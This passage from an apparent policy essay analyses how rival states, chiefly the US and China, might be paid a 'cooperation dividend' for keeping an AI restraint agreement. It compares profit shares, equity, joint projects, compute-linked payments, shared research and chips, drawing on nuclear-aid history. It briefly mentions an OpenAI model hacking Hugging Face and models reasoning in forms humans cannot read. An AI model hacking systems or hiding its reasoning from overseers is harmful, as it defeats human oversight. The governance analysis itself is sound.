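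A company might try to keep its profit artificially low, for example by making unnecessary investments. O'Keefe and colleagues tried to discourage this by making the total payment rise smoothly and by counting the profits of subsidiaries.

Under a restraint agreement, how the company spends its money would matter too. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 billion and costs of $90 billion, and owes a rival state 10% of its profit, or $1 billion. If it spends another $10 billion on research, it has no profit and owes nothing. The rival has in effect paid a tenth of the bill for research that the agreement may have been meant to limit. A payment of 1% of revenue would also start at $1 billion, and the extra research would not reduce it. But the company would owe money even in years when it made a loss.

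The Windfall Clause has "mostly sat on the shelf", according to Valenti in *The Intelligence Dividend*, a 2026 proposal for a small fee on the electricity used by large AI data centres. That fee could start before any company earned a windfall. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studied the original clause as a response to the danger of competition between AI developers. That is closer to the purpose of a cooperation dividend, but the promise still comes from companies.

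More recent plans focus on sharing AI's gains at home. Small (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth. Fortune (2026) reported that the same plan would shift taxes from wages towards corporate income and capital gains, and might tax automated labour. Saunders points out in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have each suggested some form of public stake in AI companies.

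A government needs a way to collect AI profits before it can send any abroad, so these plans could help. But they would also give voters the first claim on the money, just as Washington keeps its cut of chip sales to China. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global system because most discussion has been about national remedies.

### Shares in AI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would let foreigners own part of the companies that develop AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a system in which these companies operate under government safety rules, with legal protection against seizure, and sell shares to investors around the world. Rival governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom considers this close to the present situation, since people in most countries can already buy shares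 in Alphabet or Meta.

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. Suppose one company earned all of AI's value, which in the model above is 100 this year and grows by half each year. A state with a discount factor of 0.5 would value a fifth of the profits after this year at 60. Slightly more patient investors, with a discount factor of 0.6, would pay 180 for the same shares. An impatient government can therefore get more from shares than from a yearly payment by selling the shares to more patient investors.

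Once the recipient has sold its shares, though, it has no reason to keep the agreement. It could collect 180 one day and break out the next. The payer could prevent this by handing over a small block of shares for each year of compliance. In this example, a state that sold its shares immediately would get as much from about 2.2% of the company a year as from a yearly payment of 20% of AI's value. The recipient could sell each block when it arrived, but if it cheated, it would lose all the later ones. After ten years, however, the payer would have given away 22% of the company, so this could not go on indefinitely.

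The investors Bostrom describes pay for their shares, and a state that pays $1 billion for $1 billion worth of shares gets no reward for cooperating. To make shares a cooperation dividend, whoever offers them would have to give them away, sell them for less than they are worth, or let only complying states buy them.

In Bostrom's model, a country's conduct can affect its votes. In his example, shares of every class earn profits, but class A shares carry one vote each, class B ten and class C 1,000. Anyone might buy class A, while B and C could be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If a company had 990 class A shares and 10 class C shares, a state with 200 class A shares would receive 20% of the profits but cast under 2% of the votes. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that owning capital gives people more control than receiving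 an income, but a state with only class A shares would lose most of that advantage.

Bostrom thinks that rivals with a stake in each other's success might be less willing to race. In RAND's example, the winner's project is worth 100, the loser's is worth 20, and each country gains 16 by accelerating while its rival holds back, at a shared cost of 10. If each owned 20% of the other's project, the winner would end up with 84 and the loser with 36. The gain from accelerating would fall to 9.6, slightly less than the cost, so each country would prefer to hold back if the other did. The incentive comes from the ownership, so nobody would have to cancel anything after a breach. This works only if the winner keeps honouring the loser's shares.

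Bostrom accepts that shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. The United States might restrict sales of the most capable AI for military reasons. A rival that expected this would keep building its own, even if it trusted the United States to respect its shares. He thinks ownership might make such projects smaller or less urgent, and could be decisive if nearly everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

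Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, also objected that the model would legitimise huge gains for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that the present economic system does not usually tie rewards to such effects, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating gains people made under existing rules. Governments could still tax the very largest fortunes at higher rates.

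Critics also pointed out that China limits foreign investment and keeps considerable control over its companies, so it might struggle to offer Americans the same security. The United States restricts foreign investment too, partly through a review process that can block a foreigner from buying even a large minority stake.

The more serious difficulty for a restraint agreement is that buying new shares gives AI companies more money to develop AI. One reader suggested that governments buy only existing shares on the stock market, which would give the companies no extra cash. Announcing the agreement would also lower the value of the shares offered as a reward if investors expected a long pause to reduce profits. Bostrom has said that a pause would fit better with a different proposal.

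### Joint ownership on the Intelsat model

Governments could also own a single project together instead of buying into each other's companies. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia did this with Intelsat, which they founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members supplied capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they received the service, a return on their capital and free access to the technology.

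Members' shares depended on how much they used the system, so a country with a tenth of the traffic would provide roughly a tenth of the capital and cast a tenth of the votes. There was no traffic to measure at the start, so the founders estimated it from international telephone calls. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A measure that sounds neutral can therefore favour the party with the most influence over its definition.

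The United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat. Its share fell as new members joined, but the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. It could not make the most important decisions alone, because these required a further 12.5% of the votes, or 8.5% for some decisions if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. The founders had also promised to renegotiate. New agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of votes at 40%, however much the country used the system. Under these agreements, the American company COMSAT would also stop managing Intelsat after a transition period.

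Intelsat did what its founders wanted. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It then kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade.

Intelsat was less successful at restraint, because part-ownership did not stop members from building alternatives once they were able to. The 1964 agreements did not allow separate regional systems, so members were giving something up in return for their share, although the Europeans could not have built a competitive system at that time. The 1973 agreements created a procedure for approving separate systems, and by the 1980s Intelsat was competing with European and Arab ones. The Soviet Union stayed outside and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it remained small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

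The amount China uses a joint AI project's model would also be a poor basis for setting its share of the project. A country with good models of its own would make little use of the joint one and so receive little, even though it would have more to gain from breaking out than a country with no AI industry.

William MacAskill, a philosopher, adapted Intelsat's structure in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He would divide the ownership of an "Intelsat for AGI" as follows:

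- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other founders would hold 15% between them. They would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though only countries would vote.

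To be in good standing, a country outside the project would have to stop training frontier models without the project's permission and refrain from attacking its members. In return, it would receive equity, limited access to the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Of the designs for sharing ownership, this comes closest to a cooperation dividend, because the recipient's shares depend on its restraint.

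MacAskill's proposal still offers China little. He would encourage China to join, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But he does not propose China as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. If nearly every country qualified, China would receive roughly 1% of the project from the free shares. It could buy more, but the founders would hold 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so even if China bought every share for sale, it could not block a decision all the founders supported.

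The restraint would also be one-sided, because China would stop its own frontier training while the project funded training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would happen otherwise. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it would be worth it if a project with a long lead could slow down at dangerous moments. China would be relying on a project in which the United States could make most decisions alone, in exchange for a reward far below the 20% of AI's value that each state needs in the simplest version of the model above.

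### Payments tied to computing power

A sum of money could become hard to interpret if AI made most goods extremely cheap. Plan A therefore ties its "citizen's dividend", a yearly payment to each person, to the production of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035 for the same plan. In both accounts, the payment grows more than twentyfold within three years.

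Governments limit how much computing power and how many robots companies can add, and raise the money by auctioning permits for them, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*. The United States then divides most of the fees among its adult citizens, many of whom have lost their jobs to AI.

This is a payment from a government to its own people, and it gives neither Washington nor Beijing a reason to comply. Benzinga reports that the United States would also send about 4 billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 a year each, or $4.8 trillion in total, and that the payment would rise to $10,000 each by 2035. China would receive none of this because it would have its own boom.

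A reader's comment on *Job-Less Utopia*, a post about a book on automation, says that Plan A made the foreign payments smaller only because larger ones seemed implausible. If the $1,200 foreign payment and the $45,000 American one fall in about the same year, the foreign payment would grow roughly eightfold while the American one grew more than twentyfold. The scenario assumes that American voters would take most of the growth, even with vast sums to distribute.

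Two states could still use the permit auctions to pay each other, for example by each giving the other a tenth of its auction revenue. A government that sold permits for 10 million chips at $5,000 per chip would raise $50 billion and pay its rival $5 billion. If companies later expected each chip to earn twice as much, they might bid twice as much, which would double the payment.

Permit fees might also bring in about as much money if the agreement became stricter. If the two governments halved the number of permits, companies would compete harder for the rest, and the price might rise enough to make up for the lost sales. With a payment of $500 per new chip, the total would fall by half. But permit fees would be easy to reduce if each government could decide alone how many permits to sell, or if a few large companies agreed to keep their bids low.

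### Which measure to use

The measures differ in how easily the payer could reduce them and in how soon they would respond to an advance in AI.

| Measure | How the payer could reduce it | When it responds to an advance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Spend more, or move profits to a subsidiary | When the advance earns more than it costs | Gains that go to customers |
| Revenue | Bundle AI with other products, or give it away | When customers start paying | AI that companies use themselves |
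| Share price | Hide good news from investors | As soon as investors hear of it | Advances that companies keep secret |
| Computing output | Build less, or hide chips | When companies produce more chips | Better software |

These delays matter most after a breakthrough. Suppose an American laboratory finds a method in January that will double the value of AI the following year. China's temptation to copy the method and break out could rise at once. Share prices could too, if the laboratory announced the discovery, but revenue would not rise until the next year, and profit might take longer. Computing output might not change, because the same chips would do more.

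Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to AI. If interest rates rose, a dividend tied to share prices could shrink while the temptation to break the agreement kept growing. Revenue is steadier and harder to disguise than profit, and inspectors enforcing a limit on AI would probably be counting chips already. The parties could therefore base the dividend on both revenue and chips, for example by paying 1% of AI revenue or $100 for each chip in use, whichever was more. A company could not then escape payment by giving its models away. The fur seal treaty similarly guaranteed Canada and Japan a minimum number of skins in any year when the United States held a hunt.

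### What money cannot replace

All these measures would leave out much of AI's military value. A model that helped an army plan operations or break into enemy networks might earn very little, and a government might keep it secret. If such a model doubled the gain from a breakout, a dividend tied to revenue or profit might not change.

Even an accurate measure would not solve the problem if the recipient wanted power more than money. In the RAND example, the gain from accelerating fell from 16 to 9.6 when each country held a 20% stake in the other's project. That assumed the whole prize was money that shareholders could divide. If half of the winner's advantage were military or political, the same stakes would reduce the gain only to 12.8, which is more than the shared cost of 10, so both countries would race.

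Economic growth could also turn into military power. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they start out equal, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years and "could easily crush its rival". If the United States then paid China a fifth of its income, it would still have 2.6 times as much. To make them equal, it would have to pay about 45%, which would mean giving up its lead.

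More wealth for both countries might not help either. Bostrom notes that many people and states care about their position relative to others, and that no amount of resources can satisfy that preference for everyone. He suggests that share ownership might have to be combined with arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts. Plan A deals with unequal growth more directly, by confining AI-driven industry to special zones that the United States, China and other countries all monitor.

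## Can joint research be the dividend?

If the United States pays China $1 billion, it has $1 billion less to spend, but if it shares a method for keeping AI under control, it can still use the method itself. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the economist Paul Romer explains that two factories cannot use the same machine or engineer at the same time, but both can use the same idea. Two rival states could therefore each receive everything a joint research programme produced.

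The drawback is that nobody can take a result back. Suppose a joint programme produces one new medical treatment a year, and each treatment saves China $1 billion a year from then on. After ten years, China is saving $10 billion a year. If it then breaks the agreement, it keeps all ten treatments and loses only the later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later ones are worth $90 billion to it, the same as future treatments were worth at the start. So although China's yearly savings grow, the programme deters cheating no better than a fixed dividend would. Each year's new results would have to be worth more than the last year's to deter a growing temptation to cheat.

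### Safety, science and capability

How well joint research works as a dividend depends on what the two states study. Safety research looks for ways to make AI do what its developers intend, and to notice when it doesn't. A government has some reason to give this research away, because an accident in a rival's laboratory could harm its own people.

Applied science, such as work on medicine or energy, is closer to an ordinary benefit. It can make both countries richer without giving either the knowledge to build a more powerful model, although cheap energy would help to run data centres. Once a new drug is on sale, other countries can often copy it, but a partner can still withhold early access, the underlying data and its scientists' practical knowledge.

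Capability research, meaning better ways to build and train models, may be worth the most to a state that is behind. But a restraint agreement is meant to limit this work, and sharing it would help a recipient with a breakout more than sharing a cancer treatment would.

### What matched safety research adds

Gan shows how safety research could help an agreement last. In the main version of the model, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and the agreement can support itself until month 18.9. If the follower must do as much safety research as the leader while both countries comply, and inspectors check that it does, the agreement can support itself until month 25.5.

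The extra time comes from a lower risk of disaster. In Gan's simulation, matched research cuts the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the agreement example, lowering the assumed risk when both countries cooperate from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the value of cooperation to each country from 2.5 to 2.6, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2 and a race 1.

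Each country now gains 1.6 from cooperating instead of 1.5, so it will pay for more monitoring. Breaking out would add only 0.6 to what a country gets by complying, down from 0.7, so a 27% chance of timely discovery is now enough to deter it, compared with 32% before. With both changes, the agreement can survive until the time available to answer a breach shrinks to 5.4 months, rather than 6.9. Inspecting the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer if the increase is less than 27%.

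In Gan's model, countries match each other's effort and do not have to exchange findings. Sharing findings might bring the follower up to the same level with less effort, but after a breach a country can stop its effort and cannot take back what its rival has learnt. Gan assumes that a follower that breaks out returns to its own slower safety programme, so matched research makes cooperation safer without making a breakout safer.

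Suppose instead that the follower keeps the full benefit of what it has learnt, so that the risks of a breakout and of a race also fall by a third. In the same example, a breakout is now worth 3.5, a race 1.4 and cooperation still 2.6. The countries would need 12.6 months to answer a breach, but they have only 12 even at the start, so no agreement is possible. The shared research has reduced the fear that helped hold them back. The extra months would be cancelled even if the risks of a breakout and a race fell by only about a quarter as much as the risk of cooperating.

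The result could reverse if a race were much more dangerous. In Gan's harsher scenario, the leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after some months of safety research, so lasting knowledge would strengthen the threat. Even where shared safety research shortened an agreement, it might save lives by making the race that followed less deadly.

### Publishing without a bargain

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the American think tank Center for American Progress shortly before the two governments' September talks, recommended sharing safety research. It called on both governments to declare that the latest work on alignment (giving AI the right goals) and control (containing it if that fails) belongs in public, and to commit to publishing their own. It argues that a country gains no lasting advantage by keeping such work secret, because secrecy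 makes it more likely that someone else will lose control of an AI.

The report made four other proposals: a hotline for urgent safety concerns, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on slowing frontier AI development, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The working group would also explore a Chinese suggestion to test jointly for dangerous capabilities. American officials would begin the talks by briefing the Chinese on how an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and taking questions.

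The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might want to publish some safety work even if China published nothing. Chinese developers could build that work into their downloadable models, which people use in many countries. The think tank limits its recommendation to alignment and control because it expects China to exploit access to other American technology.

The stronger this argument is, the less useful safety research is as a dividend. If Washington would publish anyway, China would receive the research whether or not it kept the agreement. A threat to stop publishing would also be hard to believe, because carrying it out would put Americans at greater risk.

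Sharing research through a narrower channel would leave something to withhold. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing selected information about new threats and about how to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. The countries would do this through the official dialogue, and through unofficial meetings for less sensitive subjects. Each would use the information to strengthen its own safety work. Technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States, so China would probably receive most of the findings at first.

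The two governments have since agreed on an incident channel that resembles the proposed hotline, but the Shenzhen summit results reported by AsiaOne include no commitment to share or publish research. The Straits Times reported that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Opening the laboratories

*AI 2040: Plan A* would open up capability research as well. Under what it calls total research transparency, the public could get on request almost everything a researcher could see in the monitored data centres where companies train new models, including code and experimental results. Anyone could also rent computing power there and run their own experiments.

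The weights and some of the training data would stay locked away, even from the researchers. To stop anyone smuggling the weights out, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and puts a copy of all of it on the internet. At that rate, a research report would go through almost at once, but two terabytes of weights would take up the whole connection for 23 days.

The AI Futures Project compared this with three alternatives.

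| Option | Who sees the research | New models allowed? | Can outsiders judge the safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | Yes | Yes, in detail |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site; others read edited reports | Yes | It depends on the editing |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors who stay on the site and cannot send information out | Yes | No |
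| Ban on compute-intensive research | There is no large-scale research to see | No | There are no new models to judge |

Openness should lead to better rules, because academics and rival companies could check a developer's claims, whereas today officials must rely largely on the developer's own experts. But secret projects could use the published methods. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It still prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

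Openness would also reduce the temptation to race. A company that must immediately reveal a new training method gains little by finding it first. For example, AI companies today have a reason to explore models that reason in a form humans cannot read, in case a competitor does so first. If they could all see each other's work, each could wait until another began. But openness might also leave less to share, since companies would have less reason to fund useful discoveries.

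The AI Futures Project accepts that companies might avoid safety studies that could embarrass them, and that the leading companies and much of the US government would probably dislike the plan. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supports the idea in Planned Obsolescence but says it would wipe out most of the leading companies' intellectual property and give up a large part of the American lead over China. The writer expects governments to settle for outside auditing instead.

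METR's own work shows how auditors can miss things. To assess the risk of losing control of AI, it had to send companies specific questions and justify each one in advance. The writer's friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

As a dividend, total transparency has the same weakness as publishing safety research, because a state that broke the agreement could keep reading the published results. Filtered transparency gives the parties more to withdraw. If China broke the agreement, the United States could expel Chinese auditors and stop sending reports. China would then lose this information about American research just as the race resumed, and the loss would matter more as AI became more powerful.

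But China would have to open its own laboratories in return. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes China as reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control usually requires. Having to admit foreign inspectors might make joint research worth less to Beijing.

### A joint programme for middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes a joint programme with a different aim. Frontier models would be built together by "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but not enough of either to keep up alone. At the time, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

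Members would pool their resources in a few central facilities. Each could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive rights to use the models in proportion to its contribution. Members of CERN, the particle physics laboratory, similarly contribute according to an agreed formula. The programme would share its findings regularly, and some countries could join only as research partners. Abecassis and colleagues think it could attract good people, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

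Members join this programme to build frontier AI without depending on the United States or China, and it does not reward them for holding back. If it succeeded, the two leading powers would face a new competitor. The design is still useful for a restraint agreement because it links what a country receives to what it contributes, and a country that left would lose access to later models.

A fixed research budget would not be enough. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, multiplying by about 2.4 each year. A programme with $1 billion a year could pay for two such runs in 2025 but less than a sixth of one in 2028. Costs might rise more slowly under a limit on training, but a joint laboratory would still need a budget that grew with the cost of frontier training.

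A member that left would also keep what it had learnt. Frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets because a patent would reveal their methods. Unlike a patent licence, a technique cannot be withdrawn once another country's engineers have learnt it.

### Would the results keep pace?

In the simplest version of the model above, two states paying each other in money would need a total of 40% of AI's value every year. One set of new results that both could use would be enough if it were worth 20% of AI's value to each state, including what it would save or earn in later years. That is still a great deal of research, and its value would have to grow by half each year.

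AI is already doing more of the work of research. According to the Center for American Progress, one leading laboratory has reported that its models are helping to automate the development of their successors. In a smaller example from 2026, Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra for a paper, write the simulation code and edit the draft. These cases do not measure how much more each new model adds.

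The paper's model assumes that capability research speeds up tenfold, with the same computing power, between the time AI automates machine-learning engineering and the time it surpasses human scientists in every field. It also assumes that people learn the same amount from a month of safety research throughout that period.

As safety research succeeds, it also leaves less danger to remove. In Gan's model, a year of research cuts the remaining danger from a given AI system by about 64%. If the danger starts at 100, research removes 64 in the first year, 23 in the second and 8 in the third, while AI's value keeps growing. Faster research would bring these benefits sooner, but it couldn't remove more than the original 100. The yearly benefit would grow again only if the parties allowed more capable models with new dangers to study.

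Medicine and energy have no such limit in sight. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that computing power increasingly translates into research speed as AI improves, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If so, a joint laboratory with a fixed share of both countries' chips could produce more every year. Suppose its output, like capability research in Gan's model, doubles when its computing power quadruples. It would then need 2.25 times as many chips each year for its annual output to grow by half. An agreement that capped the number of chips might not allow that.

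Sharing could also become less valuable as AI gets better at research. If China would need two years to reproduce an American result, receiving it now gives China two extra years of use. If improved models let China reproduce it in six months, sharing is worth a quarter as much. The programme would then have to produce four times as many results to keep the dividend where it was.

Each side might also stop sharing its best work. *Conversations among Competitors* (Stein 2008) models rivals who exchange ideas honestly because each needs the other's latest idea to produce its own next one. In the model, more valuable ideas tend to stay within small groups. Two states with capable AI researchers of their own might need each other's ideas less and less, and either could send minor findings while keeping the important ones. Open laboratories would make it harder to hide that findings were being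 withheld.

A joint programme would hold its value longest if it relied on things that neither country could quickly replace with AI. Examples include a medical trial that needed patients in both countries and an expensive fusion experiment that they built together. If China broke the agreement, it would keep the published results but lose access to the American patients and to any equipment on American soil.

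## Does the dividend help its recipient break out?

A shared medical trial would do little to help a state train a forbidden AI model. Chips, model weights and training methods would help much more. A state that is behind values them partly because they bring it closer to the frontier, so giving them as a reward can increase the temptation the reward is meant to offset.

### When a bigger dividend does not help

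In the model above, a state that cheats gains aV once, and a is the same whatever form the dividend takes. Suppose instead that each 1% of V paid to a state raises its gain from cheating by k% of V. The gain is then (a + ks)V, and the state keeps the agreement if

s ≥ (a + ks)(1−δg)/(δg).

With a at 0.6 and δg at 0.75, as before, this simplifies to s ≥ 0.6/(3 − k).

| Value of k | Share each state needs | Both together |
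|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 120% |
| 3 or more | No share is enough | No share is enough |

When k is 3, raising the dividend adds as much to the temptation to cheat as to the later payments the state would lose by cheating, so it does not change the state's incentive.

Another drawback of chips is that the recipient keeps them. Suppose chips worth 20 would let a cheat gain an extra 10, so k is 0.5 in the first year. The recipient could cheat with two deliveries in the second year and three in the third. If deliveries grow by half each year, the total approaches three times the latest delivery, and k rises towards 1.5 if the old chips keep working. The share needed to prevent a breakout rises from 24% to 40%. A state receiving 30% would have reason to comply for two years and break out in the third. If both sides could foresee this, the agreement might never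 start.

Chips do less to discourage a breakout if they also raise b, the share of AI's value that a breakout would win for good. If giving a state chips worth another 10% of V raised b by ten percentage points, the extra chips would give it no more reason to hold back. They would also leave less time to respond, since in Gan's model a follower with more computing power catches up sooner.

### What nuclear aid did

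Governments have faced this problem with nuclear technology since the 1950s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states technology in return for restraint, but that technology can also help them make weapons. A power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used records of about 2,470 cases of civilian nuclear assistance to test whether such help spreads nuclear weapons. He found that even training scientists or supplying research and power reactors made a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them.

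Suppliers do not seem to have chosen recipients mainly with this danger in mind. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little evidence that non-proliferation norms explained who received help.

Two other political scientists studied which kinds of help mattered, using national projects that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supported between 1972 and 2010. These ranged from medicine and farming to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes finding uranium and turning it into fuel. Countries with weapons programmes took part in many more fuel-cycle projects than other countries did, but in slightly fewer industrial and medical ones. A general interest in nuclear technology would probably have led them to take part in more projects of every kind. Fuel-cycle projects cost the agency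 only about $6.6 million in 2010, less than 6% of its project spending.

This pattern could mean that fuel-cycle aid tempted countries to seek a bomb, or that countries already seeking one asked for the aid. The second explanation should worry a government offering an AI dividend just as much. A state planning to cheat would bargain for whichever reward would most help it do so, so it might be a warning sign if a recipient kept turning down hosted models and asking for unrestricted chips.

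Pakistan shows how aid can contribute to a weapons programme. According to a former IAEA inspector, all the uranium in its weapons programme came from sources that the agency's projects had helped to develop. Former officials said that until 2005 the agency's safeguards department reviewed projects only after the event. Member states that wanted to object often had little information. The US government flagged 1,565 projects between 1998 and 2006 as possible risks, and only 3% of them came with more than a title. The staff who selected the projects were also responsible for promoting nuclear technology, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. An office responsible for maintaining a dividend would have a similar reason to play down the risks of paying it.

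Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a more reassuring result. Countries with nuclear energy programmes (those running or building power reactors) were not significantly more likely than other countries to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build. But he argues that they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, because the country buys from foreign firms, has reactors and scientists that spies can watch, and usually has to let inspectors in. An energy programme also gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Governments created many of these restraints because they feared that reactors would spread weapons, and the restraints may be part of the reason that fear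 proved wrong. Miller also cites Fred McGoldrick, who observed that most nuclear-armed states relied mainly on dedicated military programmes, illegal purchases and deliberate help from states that already had the bomb.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann looked at assistance and Miller looked at whether a country had an energy programme. A training course can teach useful skills without bringing in inspectors, whereas a large reactor is hard to hide. Neither result proves cause and effect, since countries did not receive reactors or training at random.

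Miller's argument also holds in the model above. Suppose both states receive cash and a breach would stay secret for an extra year. Each state then needs 47% of V. If they received chips instead, with k at 1, and the accompanying inspectors could detect a breach a year sooner, each would need only 30%. Although chips would make cheating more tempting, the agreement would be easier to sustain with them than with cash as long as k stayed below about 1.7.

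### The dry tinder problem

Forethought's July 2026 critique of Plan A describes a similar danger on a much larger scale. Its "dry tinder" includes both the growing stock of chips and published training methods that governments have banned as too dangerous. A state that broke the agreement could apply all of these methods almost at once, on far more powerful hardware than existed when the agreement began.

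The number of companies and countries able to break out would also grow through the 2030s. Each would have to worry that another might break out first, which would give it a reason to go first.

China would gain the most ground on the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 they have 35% and 20%, so the American advantage falls from ten to one to less than two to one. Open research would also help China catch up on methods. If the agreement then collapsed and both countries kept their data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than before it signed.

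If the two powers destroyed each other's new data centres, as Plan A threatens, the ten-to-one ratio would return. But China would keep the published methods and probably much of what it had learnt about making chips. A cheat might also copy its new model's weights to a safe place before its data centres were hit. It could then rebuild quickly if its chip factories and robots survived, so its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too. Forethought points out that this would mean wrecking most of the physical economy.

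A third power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy them all alone. The United States would have to trust China to help stop a European breakout.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an ordinary race were 99% likely to end in human extinction, a faster one could not be much worse. But if a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, with a 10% risk of extinction, the plan could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

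Kokotajlo accepted much of this criticism when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He agreed that governments might decline to destroy the data centres because of the economic cost. But he expects this mainly when they think the new AI is probably safe, since a government that feared being conquered or killed would accept almost any loss to stop it. He thinks that even if governments misjudged the danger, the world would be better off for having had several slower years to prepare.

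He also defended building up chips while holding back new methods, because governments can remove chips but cannot "uninvent" an algorithm. More copies of a familiar kind of AI are also less likely than a new kind to defeat existing safety techniques. And extra chips could make it practical to use safer designs that are less efficient. If a design whose reasoning people could read needed ten times the computing power, a year or two of growth might provide it. Even so, he said he would be very happy with Forethought's alternative of restricting hardware.

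He may also expect a somewhat slower dash than Forethought does. He told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make a dash about three times as fast, rather than five times. At that speed, in the earlier example of a rival that needs 30 days to respond, the cheat could finish first from about spring 2033, only about a year later than under the fivefold estimate.

The more basic difficulty with a dividend is that Plan A may later have to destroy the data centres it gives countries as a reward, and doing so could start a war.

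Chips probably matter more than methods for breaking out. One branch of the scenario describes a secret Chinese project with the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide in early 2029. The project can read almost all the published research, but it would not reach superintelligence until about 2044. If that is roughly right, methods are of limited use to a state with few chips, though a far more efficient method could change this.

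### How much the first to cheat could gain

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on AI chips with a secure processor, which could prove what the chip had been used for or stop it from doing forbidden work. They compare these agreements by how much the first state to cheat could improve its chance of winning the race under each one.

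Their model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A state keeps the agreement if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after cheating first < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. The model understates the incentive to cheat in one respect, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. A government that expected to survive defeat would be more willing to risk cheating.

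In this model, the form of the dividend matters. Suppose a state that cheats first has a 70% chance of winning, so cheating is worth about 0.95 and the agreement holds. A cash dividend that adds 0.1 to the value of cooperation, raising it to 1.1, makes the agreement safer. If the dividend is instead paid in chips that are also worth 0.1 to the recipient but raise its chance of winning to 85%, cheating is worth about 1.15. That is more than the 1.1 from cooperating, so the dividend breaks an agreement that would have held without it. Starting from the 74% threshold, a dividend of 0.1 can offset an increase of only about seven percentage points in the chance of winning.

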